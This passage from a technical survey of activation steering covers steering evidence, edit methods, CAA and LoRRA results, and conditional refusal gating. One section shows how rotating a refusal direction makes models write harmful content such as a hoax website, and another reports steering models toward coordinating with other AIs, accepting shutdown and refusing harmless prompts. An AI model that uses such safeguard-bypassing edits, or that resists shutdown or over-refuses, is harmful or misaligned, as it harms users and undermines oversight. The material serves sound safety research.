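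Zou and colleagues ask for four kinds of evidence, which they call correlation, manipulation, termination and recovery. These are useful for judging how much each experiment shows.

**Correlation** supports the first premise. Zou and colleagues measure it by how accurately the direction predicts the concept, both on data like the training examples and on other kinds of data. Their truthfulness directions performed similarly when extracted from three different sets of examples, which they interpret as a sign of a consistent internal concept. This makes it unlikely that a quirk of any one set explains the result, but a property shared by all three still could. They also distinguish a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes. A direction extracted from true and false statements could track either the facts or the model's beliefs, which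 differ only where the model is mistaken.

**Manipulation**, which means strengthening or suppressing the activity, supports the second premise. A sensible baseline includes a random vector of the same length, because any large enough push will change the output somehow. A positive result shows that the edit causes the change, but not whether the model ever produces that change in the same way without the edit.

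**Ablation**, or removing the activity along a direction, tests whether that activity is necessary. Both results are ambiguous. If performance holds up, the model may have a second copy of the information in another direction. If performance falls, the ablation may have removed other information too. In the earlier example, removing all activity along the honesty direction (1, 0) also removes part of the formality vector.

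**Recovery** tests sufficiency by removing the concept completely and then putting back only the identified activity. It comes closest to testing what the third line of the inference asserts. However, if traces of the concept survive the removal, they may contribute to the result. A sufficient vector also isn't necessarily unique. On the forum LessWrong, the researcher jacob g w reported finding several steering vectors in one language model that produce very similar behaviour. If each of them is sufficient, none is obviously *the* representation.

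### How both premises can be true and the conclusion false

In 2023 Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an interpretability illusion in which a direction passes both tests for the wrong reasons. Two coordinates are enough to reproduce it. Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for honest text and −1 for dishonest text, but no later layer uses it. Suppose the second coordinate controls how honest the output is, but is 0 on all ordinary text. The model actually computes honesty elsewhere.

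Honest states score 0.71 on the direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$ and dishonest states score −0.71, so $v$ separates the examples perfectly. To test for causation, a researcher takes the dishonest state (−1, 0) and replaces its component along $v$ with the one from the honest state (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The output becomes more honest because the second coordinate has risen from 0 to 1, although it was 0 in both original states. The edit has activated a dormant mechanism, and $v$ separates the examples only because it includes the first coordinate, which correlates with honesty but has no effect on the output.

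Ablation, which removes the projection onto $v$, also gives the wrong answer here. It turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5), which changes the output and makes the direction look necessary. Testing the components separately reveals the error. Adding (1, 0) has no effect, and adding (0, 1) has the whole effect even though the examples never differ in that coordinate.

A mean difference would not fall for this particular trap. The average honest state minus the average dishonest one is (2, 0), which points along the inert coordinate, and steering with it would visibly fail. More generally, let $g$ be any quantity that later layers compute as a dot product with the hidden state, and let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the two group averages. Then

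$$g \cdot (\mu^+ - \mu^-) = g \cdot \mu^+ - g \cdot \mu^-$$

The left side is the effect of steering with the mean difference, and the right side is how much the positive and negative examples already differ in $g$. So a mean difference can change such a quantity only if the quantity already differs between the two sets of examples. This is not guaranteed for a vector optimised for its effect on the output. Even with a mean difference, the quantity that differs may be a confound, such as length, and the equation holds only for linear effects.

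### One vector for four tasks

*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) is the most direct recent attack on the hypothesis, and it focuses on non-linear effects. Hewitt set out to show that adding and scaling, which Olah considers the essential part of the hypothesis, fail in common language models.

In one experiment, Hewitt used gradient descent to learn a single vector $v$ and four coefficients, one for each of four tasks. Steering with $\alpha_1 v$ produces only the first task's behaviour, $\alpha_2 v$ only the second's, and so on. One of the tasks is to write responses that a judge model rates as negative in sentiment. A larger coefficient therefore gives a different concept, whereas under the hypothesis it should give more of the same one.

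In the other experiment, Hewitt learned two vectors that each steer the model well toward a different task. Their sum steers it toward a third, unrelated task. If adding the vectors combined their effects, the model should have shown both of the original behaviours.

A feed-forward network has the means to do this. Let $s$ be a hidden state's score along some direction, and consider

$$\max(0, s-1) - 2\max(0, s-2) + \max(0, s-3)$$

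This quantity is zero up to $s = 1$, rises to 1 at $s = 2$, and is zero again from $s = 3$ onwards. Three simple units are therefore enough to respond to one range of strengths and ignore the rest, and other units could respond to other ranges. This example doesn't show whether Hewitt's vectors work this way, but it does show that the architecture doesn't require a greater strength to produce more of the same effect.

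The experiment casts doubt on the usual inference that successful steering reveals what a vector represents, because Hewitt's vector would then represent four different things, depending on its length. In practice, a developer who has tested an honesty vector at one strength has learned little about its effects at double that strength. A developer who has tested honesty and refusal vectors separately still has to test them together.

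An obvious objection is that Hewitt searched for these vectors using an objective that rewards the odd behaviour. With thousands of numbers to adjust, optimisation perhaps unsurprisingly found one. Such vectors may not be typical, and a mean difference, which isn't optimised for its effects, could be better behaved.

Hewitt anticipates this and disagrees. He sees no reason to regard mean differences, or the features of a sparse autoencoder, as more natural than learned vectors. He argues that averages of hidden states in a high-dimensional space are odd objects too, and that learned vectors steer better while preserving text quality. He challenges anyone who relies on naturalness to define it in a way that excludes his counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist. He also accepts that some directions may be truly linear, but he objects to treating linearity as something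 safety work can depend on.

A natural edit could be defined as one that keeps the edited state within the range that ordinary text produces. But adding a mean difference can also push a state outside that range. In the six-state example used earlier, the positive states average (4, 2) and the mean difference is (3, 4). Adding it to a state that is already positive gives about (7, 6), well outside the sample. So to claim that an edit is natural, a developer has to check its strength and the states it applies to, regardless of how the vector was obtained.

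### Do contrast vectors behave any better?

Hewitt's two experiments use learned vectors, so they don't show how vectors computed from contrasts behave when someone scales or adds them. The equation above gives the contrastive vectors some advantage for small, roughly linear effects, but the evidence about what they represent is less encouraging.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla statistically tested the usual inference that a steering vector encodes a concept. If it does, rewriting the vector in terms of a sparse autoencoder's features should produce that concept's feature more often than chance. Shukla used 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. The matching feature appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than chance.

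The vectors may steer the model without representing their concepts, or the autoencoder's features may not capture well what the model represents. Hewitt's doubts about whether such features are natural apply here too. Either way, two popular methods for finding a concept's direction disagree almost completely in this model, so if a concept has a single direction, at most one of them has found it.

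Even a well-chosen concept may correspond to more than one direction in the model. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, extracted vectors for risk-taking by nine methods in four open-weight models. They applied the same edit at the same strength while a model answered a questionnaire about its attitude to risk and while it performed a task that involved taking risks. The directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. A developer who used questionnaires both to find a "caution" vector and to test it could therefore conclude that it worked, even though it might have little effect on the model's behaviour.

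### How much linearity a guardrail needs

A defender of steering can concede most of this and still say that approximate linearity is enough for control. The argument has a sound mathematical core. Let $f(h)$ be some measure of behaviour, such as the log-odds that the model refuses. If $f$ is smooth, then for a small coefficient $\alpha$

$$f(h + \alpha v) \approx f(h) + \alpha\, v \cdot \nabla f(h)$$

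where the gradient $\nabla f(h)$ is the direction in which $f$ rises fastest from $h$. Small edits therefore have nearly proportional effects in any smooth network, whether or not its concepts are directions.

But the gradient depends on $h$. For one vector to work on every input, $v \cdot \nabla f(h)$ must keep the same sign, and preferably a similar size, across all the hidden states the guardrail is applied to. Smoothness doesn't guarantee that. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, starts from the observation that the same vector for a concept works on one sample and fails on the next, whereas the linear hypothesis suggests a single global direction. The approximation also may not hold for the large coefficients that developers often need to get a visible change.

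The evidence a developer needs depends on the job. A monitor only has to read the concept accurately on new inputs, whether or not the model uses the direction. An edit has to change behaviour reliably over the inputs and strengths that will occur in use, which requires manipulation experiments across that whole range. Termination and recovery become essential for explaining the model, or for arguing that a guardrail will hold in untested situations because it acts on the model's own concept of harm. Hewitt advises practitioners to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complicated way, and to put their effort into strong evaluations.

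## Editing hidden states along a direction

A developer who has found a direction must then choose how to edit hidden states with it. The common edits differ in how far they move a hidden state and which parts of it they leave unchanged. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the hidden state is $h = (2, 1)$, the unit direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the score $h \cdot u$ is 2. A second hidden state, $(1, -1)$, has a score of −0.2 and helps show how the edits differ.

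### Adding, removing and amplifying

Addition shifts every hidden state by the same vector:

$$h' = h + \alpha u$$

Adding $\alpha u$ to a hidden state changes its score by the steering coefficient $\alpha$ and leaves the part perpendicular to $u$ unchanged. With $\alpha = -1$, the state (2, 1) becomes (1.4, 0.2) and its score falls from 2 to 1. The state (1, −1) becomes (0.4, −1.8) and its score falls from −0.2 to −1.2. Addition preserves the differences between states because it shifts them all by the same amount, regardless of how much of the concept each contained.

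Removal, also called directional ablation, subtracts the whole projection:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot u)\,u$$

Now (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), and (1, −1) becomes (1.12, −0.84). Both have a score of 0. Removal is addition with a coefficient that depends on the state, so the developer has no strength to tune. It also erases any difference between the two states along $u$. Later layers can add the component back, so a developer who wants to keep it out has to repeat the removal there. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, object that removal doesn't allow partial suppression and can't push a state to the opposite side, where negative scores may have their own meaning. Multiplying the subtracted term by a fraction would allow partial suppression, but it still couldn't push a state to the opposite side.

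Zou and colleagues also use a sign-dependent edit, which they call a piece-wise operation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(h \cdot u)\,u$$

With a positive $\alpha$, this edit increases the magnitude of the score. For $\alpha = 1$, the score of (2, 1) rises from 2 to 3 and that of (1, −1) falls from −0.2 to −1.2. The perpendicular part and the sign of the score don't change. The edit suits a developer who wants a model to react more strongly to a distinction it already makes, such as harmful versus harmless. It is a poor way to make a model more honest, because it would push dishonest states further towards dishonesty. It also separates nearby states whose scores are on either side of zero. For $\alpha = 1$, two states with scores of 0.01 and −0.01 end up about 2 apart.

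The manipulation and ablation tests described earlier also work by adding or removing a direction. Zou and colleagues used both tests in Llama 2 13B Chat on candidate directions representing how pleasant a situation is. They added and subtracted each candidate while the model continued 250 half-finished scenarios, and used a sentiment classifier to check whether the continuations changed as intended. They then removed each candidate and measured how far the model's accuracy dropped. The direction from logistic regression, a kind of linear probe, classified the scenarios best but hardly changed the continuations. The mean difference did best overall across the tests.

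### Rotation

Rotation keeps the length of the hidden state and changes its angle. It needs a plane, so the developer chooses a second unit vector $w$ perpendicular to $u$. If $P(h)$ is the part of the state that lies in this plane, then rotating it to a target angle $\theta$ from $u$ gives

$$h' = h - P(h) + \lVert P(h) \rVert\,(\cos\theta\; u + \sin\theta\; w)$$

In two dimensions the plane of rotation is the whole space, and $w$ can be (0.8, −0.6). The state (2, 1) has length 2.24 and lies about 27 degrees from $u$. Rotating it to about 63 degrees from $u$ gives (2.2, −0.4), which has a score of 1. Subtracting $u$ once also gave a score of 1 but shortened the state to a length of 1.41. The rotation keeps the length by doubling the part along $w$ from 1 to 2. In a 4,096-dimensional space, the rotation would not change the part of the state in the other 4,094 dimensions.

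| Edit | (2, 1) becomes | Score | (1, −1) becomes | Score | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract $u$ once | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | (0.4, −1.8) | −1.2 | Perpendicular part, gaps between states |
| Remove the component | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | (1.12, −0.84) | 0 | Perpendicular part |
| Amplify by sign | (2.6, 1.8) | 3 | (0.4, −1.8) | −1.2 | Perpendicular part, sign of the score |
| Rotate to 63° | (2.2, −0.4) | 1 | (1.39, −0.25) | 0.63 | Length, everything outside the plane |

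The rotation moves every state to the same angle, so it lowers one state's score and raises the other's. Vu and Nguyen also define a rotation by a fixed number of degrees, which would keep the angles between states, but they steer by rotating to a target angle.

The argument for rotation rests on how current models process hidden states. In Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state to a standard length before each attention and feed-forward part, so the input to those parts depends mainly on the state's direction. This makes large additions along $u$ risky, because they leave the part perpendicular to $u$ unchanged but rescaling then shrinks it. For example, adding $10u$ to (2, 1) gives (8, 9), which has length 12.04. The perpendicular part still has length 1, but it has fallen from 45% of the state's length to 8%, and rescaling keeps it at 8%. In a real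 model, the perpendicular part holds nearly everything else the model has computed about the text.

With normalisation, Vu and Nguyen can treat the older edits as special cases of rotation in the plane that contains $h$ and $u$. Removal always rotates the state to 90 degrees from $u$. Addition rotates it towards $u$ or its opposite, as far as the coefficient allows but never past either. Their method uses one fixed plane for the whole model. They take $u$ to be the mean difference most similar to those from other layers, and derive $w$ from the direction in which the layers' mean differences vary most. They acknowledge that this choice is a heuristic.

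They extracted a refusal direction from 416 harmful and 512 harmless instructions, and tested it on 104 other harmful requests in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. As they moved the target angle around the circle in steps of 10 degrees, the models went from refusing to complying and back. When asked to create a hoax website that would cause panic, Qwen2.5 7B refused at 20 degrees and wrote the site at 200. At 100 degrees it refused to build a real site but then described a fictional one, and at 300 it offered to help with a site about spotting misinformation. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect in five of the six models.

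These results come from a conditional variant of the edit, which rotates only states with a positive score. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every state, the models with 7 billion parameters or more stayed coherent, but both 3B models often produced nonsense and sometimes refused English prompts in Chinese or other languages.

Rotation has done less well on other behaviours. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applied it to sycophancy at a single layer and reports an average gain of only 2.2 percentage points. The paper suggests that moving every state to the same angle suits a yes-or-no behaviour such as refusal better than a graded one. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) compares six ways of steering and finds that the angle largely explains the change in meaning. At high strengths, however,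 strictly preserving the length of the hidden state can damage the model's capabilities and sharply raise perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a model, and researchers use high values as a sign of poor fluency.

### Fixed vectors, contrast vectors and LoRRA

Each of these edits can use a vector that the developer computed in advance, such as the reading vector of Zou and colleagues, which pushes the hidden states in the same direction for every input. Their alternative is the contrast vector, which the program recomputes for each input. The program runs the user's text through the model once with the instruction "Give a truthful answer" and once with "Give an untruthful answer". It subtracts the second set of hidden states from the first and adds the difference to the hidden states of the ordinary run.

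An edit at one layer changes the hidden states at every later layer, so if all the contrast vectors were computed at once, those for later layers would be out of date when applied. Zou and colleagues therefore start at the earliest layer they want to edit and apply its contrast vector before computing the one for the next layer. The extra passes through the model more than triple the computation needed to run it.

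Low-Rank Representation Adaptation, or LoRRA, moves this cost to training. For each example in a set of ordinary instructions and responses, the original model supplies a target for the hidden state at layer $l$:

$$t_l = h_l + \alpha\,(h_l^+ - h_l^-) + \beta\, v_l$$

Here $h_l$ comes from the neutral prompt, $h_l^+$ and $h_l^-$ come from the truthful and untruthful instructions, and $v_l$ is an optional reading vector. Training adjusts a second copy of the model until its hidden states over the response tokens come close to these targets when it is given the neutral prompt. The original weights stay frozen, and training changes only small matrices attached to the attention weights. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 addition to it has 65,536 trainable numbers. The developer can later merge the additions into the weights so that the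 model runs at its normal speed. Like any fine-tuning, however, the merged edit affects every prompt.

In 2023, Zou and colleagues compared these methods on the version of TruthfulQA where the model has to give the highest probability to the one true option. They took the texts for the reading vectors and for LoRRA from a general set of instructions unrelated to the test.

| Method | Llama 2 7B Chat | Llama 2 13B Chat |
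|---|---|---|
| No edit | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Single-pair addition (a variant) | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Fixed reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The contrast vector raised the 7B model's accuracy by about 17 points, compared with 3 for the fixed vector. The contrast between two instructions thus improved accuracy, although directly telling the models to be more truthful had not. The edited 7B model still did worse than a direction used only to score the answer options, which reached 55% to 59% on the same questions, so its answers did not reflect some of the information in its hidden states.

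Zou and colleagues also used LoRRA to make models less immoral and less power-seeking in 30 text-based games. In the 7B model, the benchmark's immorality score fell from 100.2 to 93.5 and its power score from 106.2 to 100.0, while the game reward fell only from 19.5 to 19.4. These changes are modest, but they were measured over sequences of actions rather than answers to test questions.

### Contrastive activation addition on Llama 2

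The contrastive activation addition of Panickssery and colleagues uses the simplest combination, a fixed vector and addition. In their 2023 tests on Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat, they rescaled the vectors for the seven behaviours to the same length, so that a coefficient of 1 changed the hidden states by the same amount for each. They added each vector at every token after the user's prompt. They tested each behaviour on 50 held-out questions with two possible answers, and the score is the average probability the model gives to the answer showing the behaviour.

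The table below gives the results of editing layer 13 of the 13B model. The last two columns add a request for the behaviour in a system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added | System prompt alone | System prompt, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
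| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| "Survival instinct" | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Despite the name, a high "survival instinct" score appears to mean that the model accepts being switched off. The corresponding system prompt tells the model not to care about survival, and in the published examples the model agrees to be unplugged when the vector is added.

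For six behaviours, adding the vector raised the score and subtracting it lowered the score. The effect was clearest for corrigibility, which rose from 0.57 to 0.83 or fell to 0.45. The exception was sycophancy, where adding the vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60. With 50 questions, that drop may be noise, but there is no sign of the intended increase. Panickssery and colleagues also used the same held-out questions to compare layers, so these figures may slightly overstate the effect.

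When the system prompt encouraged the behaviour, adding the vector raised the score for five of the seven behaviours and lowered it for sycophancy and refusal. When the prompt discouraged the behaviour, subtracting the vector lowered six of the seven scores further, including corrigibility, which fell from 0.53 to 0.32. Panickssery and colleagues note that better prompts might have narrowed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) has since found a similar benefit for instructions. In the models tested, prompting and steering together produced better compliance than prompting alone, although some models became less coherent.

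#### Open-ended answers and fine-tuning

A guardrail has to work on free text, so Panickssery and colleagues also asked open questions and had GPT-4 rate the answers out of 10. When asked whether people should eat only dessert, the 7B model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector at a coefficient of 2 and advised against it at −2. A coefficient of 1 raised the average rating for corrigibility from 2.82 to 4.70 and for preferring immediate rewards from 1.65 to 4.38.

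The edits barely changed refusal, which was rated 4.62 without an edit, 4.62 with the vector added and 4.60 with it subtracted. On the multiple-choice questions, adding the vector had raised the same model's score from 0.74 to 0.89, and subtracting it had lowered the score to 0.42. A developer who relied on the multiple-choice scores would have badly overestimated the vector's effect on the refusal rating, at least at that strength.

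They then fine-tuned the 7B model on the questions that had supplied the vectors. For five of the seven behaviours, fine-tuning towards the behaviour raised its rating on open questions more than adding the vector did. The vector did better for sycophancy, where fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions did not carry over to open ones and lowered the rating from 0.58 to 0. Using both methods raised the corrigibility rating to 7.28, compared with 6.49 for fine-tuning alone, but the combination sometimes lowered ratings. For example, adding the refusal vector to a model fine-tuned to refuse reduced its rating from 5.34 to 4.42.

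#### The MMLU check and high coefficients

To look for side effects, Panickssery and colleagues tested the 13B model on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. They took ten questions from each subject, reduced the options to two, and measured the average probability the model gave to the right answer. It was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various vectors added or subtracted. They concluded that steering doesn't significantly affect performance.

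That conclusion seems too generous. Random guessing between two options would score 0.5, so the unedited model was only 0.13 above chance, and a drop to 0.57 removes nearly half of that margin. Some of the largest drops came from edits that a safety developer would want. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered the score to 0.57, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered it to 0.58, and adding the refusal vector lowered it to 0.59. On TruthfulQA, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's score slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62.

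GPT-4 and human readers both judged the text to be worse at larger coefficients, so Panickssery and colleagues kept the range small. They thought that editing fewer, better-chosen tokens might allow larger coefficients. Turner and colleagues found a similar trade-off with single-pair vectors. In OPT, an older model from Meta, steering lowered average toxicity from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a perplexity-based measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were smaller in Llama 3 8B.

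An edit's effect also depends on the layer where it is made. In the 7B model, Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from layer 13 also worked when added at other layers, and worked even better at some earlier ones. Their effect dropped steeply from around layer 17, possibly because the model had already used the information by then. Vectors from the base model also steered the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15, so Meta's chat training seems to have left these directions largely in place.

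### Newer models and stricter tests

The closest follow-up, *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), tested the same seven behaviours in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The best layers for Llama 2 were 11 to 13, close to the original finding of layer 13. In Qwen2.5 they were 17 to 19 out of 28, so a developer can't assume that the best layer in one model will also be the best in another.

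Raj chose the layer on one set of questions, then looked for the coefficient between −2 and 2 that changed the behaviour most without lowering scores on three benchmarks, including MMLU, by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The lower end of the confidence interval also had to stay within the limit. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions. The average shift in probability was 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings and 0.124 on the new ones. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors made from the same pairs with positive and negative swapped at random, so the effect depends on the contrast within the pairs and not just on the length of the vector.

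The limits on capability loss were harder to meet. At the 1-point limit, 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and sign had no useful edit, and only 9 of the other 24 passed both the behaviour and capability tests on new questions. The number that passed was 40 of 55 at the 3-point limit and 43 of 56 at the 5-point limit. Raj warns that the 1-point result may partly reflect wide confidence intervals, because a harmless edit can fail such a strict test by chance.

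Performance still worsened outside the three protected benchmarks. With the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. The GSM8K test used only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases.

A judge model rated each open-ended answer from 0 to 4. Raj found the same unevenness as in 2023, though for different behaviours.

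| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No edit | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering sycophancy, which had failed on the 13B model's multiple-choice questions, now worked in both directions. Subtracting the refusal vector reduced refusals, but adding it did not increase them. Adding and subtracting the hallucination vector both made hallucination slightly worse. The small differences are uncertain because the test used 24 prompts per behaviour and no human checked the judge, but the table gives a developer little reason to expect that adding a refusal vector will increase refusals. Some edits also made Llama 3.1 write without stopping, and Raj had to exclude those prompts.

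How much capability a model loses from an edit depends heavily on how the developer sets the edit's strength. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B at every layer and chose the strength that changed the target behaviour most, without limiting side effects. They scored free-text TruthfulQA answers on whether they were both true and informative, so the figures aren't comparable with those from 2023. The GSM8K and ARC (school science) results are averages over edits for truthfulness and three other behaviours.

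| Method | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 46.1 | 75.2 | 66.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 76.8 | 14.0 | 25.0 |
| Rotation | 56.9 | 60.5 | 59.2 |
| Fine-tuning with small added matrices | 55.4 | 29.0 | 38.5 |

Contrastive activation addition greatly improved truthfulness but almost destroyed the model's ability to do mathematics. The model scored 25% on ARC, about what guessing among four options would give. Rotation gained about a third as much on TruthfulQA and kept most of the model's ability. Fine-tuning also reduced that ability a great deal, so the damage isn't unique to editing hidden states. Contrastive activation addition lowered the GSM8K score by 61 points here, while the same basic method lowered it by 10 points in Raj's study. Raj, however, edited one layer and rejected strengths that did too much damage to the protected benchmarks.

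Editing hidden states can lower the benchmark scores of larger models too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested several edits on Llama 3.3 70B, and some left its scores close to normal. One edit had little effect on scores when it steered towards compassion but lowered the MMLU score by 16 points when it steered towards honesty. The edit was meant to correct hidden states on the dishonest side of a boundary, but in this model the hidden states of neutral text also fell on that side.

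## Deciding when to edit: conditions and thresholds

Adding a refusal vector to every hidden state makes a model refuse harmful requests, but it can also make the model refuse nearly everything else. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, measured this in Qwen 1.5 Chat, a model with 1.8 billion parameters. With the vector added, the model refused all 450 harmful prompts in their test and 96.4% of the 500 harmless ones. Without it, the model refused none of the harmless prompts. When they asked the steered model to name two countries that use the euro, it replied that it was unable to provide the information. A gate can restrict the edit to prompts the model should refuse, if it identifies those prompts correctly.

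### Conditional Activation Steering

Lee and colleagues' method, CAST, uses two vectors. For the refusal vector, they combined 100 everyday instructions with 100 pairs of typical openings, one from a refusal ("Sorry I can't") and one from a compliant answer ("Sure! Let me"), which gave 10,000 contrast pairs. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each opening. For the condition vector, they compared 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, with as many harmless instructions, and averaged over all the tokens of each prompt. Both vectors are first principal components. CAST avoids the centring problem described earlier because it centres the hidden states rather than the differences within pairs, which keeps the gap between the two groups in the data.

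When a user sends a prompt, CAST works as follows:

1. The model processes the prompt up to a chosen layer, which is layer 8 in Qwen 1.5 1.8B.
2. The program measures how similar the hidden state $h$ is to its own projection onto the condition vector $c$.
3. It compares this similarity with a threshold $\theta$.
4. If the prompt passes the test, the program adds the refusal vector at a set of later layers (10 to 20 in this model) while the model writes its answer.

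The program runs the test only once, on the prompt. If the answer turns harmful halfway through, nothing triggers the edit.

The similarity in the second step is simpler than it looks. The projection is $p = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\,c$, so $h \cdot p = (c \cdot h)^2 / (c \cdot c)$, and the length of $p$ is $|c \cdot h| / \lVert c \rVert$. The cosine similarity between $h$ and $p$ is therefore

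$$s = \frac{h \cdot p}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert p \rVert} = \frac{|c \cdot h|}{\lVert c \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert}$$

which is the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the hidden state and the condition vector. Suppose that $c$ is (0, 1) and the threshold is 0.4. The state (2, 1) scores $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$ and triggers the edit. The state (3, 1) scores $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$ and doesn't, although it extends just as far along $c$, because the rest of the vector is longer. The state (2, −1) also scores 0.45 and triggers the edit, although it points away from the condition vector, because the absolute value discards the sign. This causes errors only if the hidden states of real prompts fall on both sides of zero.

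In practice, Lee and colleagues apply tanh to each coordinate of the projection before comparing it with $h$, which they say makes the behaviour more predictable. Tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, shrinking large coordinates more than small ones. It doesn't reliably restore the sign. In the example, the projection has only one non-zero coordinate, so all three scores stay the same.

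The test can also run in the opposite direction. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model based on Llama 3 8B, CAST adds the refusal vector when the similarity is *below* 0.048. This can happen because the principal component is the direction along which the groups differ, and harmful prompts don't necessarily score higher on it. For example, if harmless states lie around (3, 2) and harmful ones around (3, 0.5), the direction that separates them is still (0, 1), but the harmless states score 0.55 on it and the harmful ones 0.16.

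Lee and colleagues therefore run a grid search over the layers in the first half of the model, a range of thresholds and both directions of comparison, and keep the combination with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the test flags). The results don't transfer between models. Useful thresholds were between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for the harmfulness condition in Zephyr.

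### Results on seven models

The table shows the percentage of prompts that each model refused, with harmful prompts first and harmless ones second.

| Model | No edit | Refusal vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
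| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

The gate removed most refusals of harmless prompts in every model and kept most refusals of harmful ones. For comparison, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, refused 76.2% of the same harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. CAST brought several models with weak safety training to about Llama's level without changing their weights. It made little difference to Qwen 1.5 32B, which already refused most of the harmful prompts.

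The test was fairly easy, however. Lee and colleagues took the harmful test prompts from a benchmark called Sorry-Bench and had a language model write the harmful training prompts as variations on prompts from the same benchmark. All the harmless prompts, for training and testing, came from a single collection of everyday instructions called Alpaca. A gate could therefore have done well partly by learning to tell the two collections apart by their style or topics. The method of counting refusals was also lenient. A response counted if a classifier labelled it a refusal or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "harmful" and "illegal", so a helpful answer with a legal warning could count as a refusal.

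### When harmful prompts are rare

A false refusal rate of 2.2% sounds low, but what it means for users depends on how many prompts are harmful. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that are harmful, $r$ the rate at which the model refuses them, and $q$ the rate at which it refuses harmless ones. The share of refusals that are correct is

$$\frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,q}$$

In the test of Qwen 1.5 1.8B, nearly half the prompts were harmful. The model refused 408 harmful prompts and 11 harmless ones, so 97% of its refusals were correct. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, only about 4% of its refusals would be correct at the same refusal rates. Out of 100,000 prompts, the model would refuse about 91 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,198 (2.2%) of the 99,900 harmless ones.

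For half of the refusals to be correct at this base rate, the false refusal rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or one harmless prompt in 1,100. A test with 500 harmless prompts can't establish a rate that low. Even if the model had refused none of them, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.6%. It refused 11, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 4%.

The same problem affects the choice of threshold. The grid search used equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so it weighted false alarms and misses about equally. A developer who expects few harmful prompts may prefer a stricter threshold, which catches fewer of them but affects far fewer harmless users. The right balance depends on how much damage each kind of error does. A developer might accept 24 false refusals for each correct one for bomb-making, but probably not for mild rudeness.

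### Combining conditions

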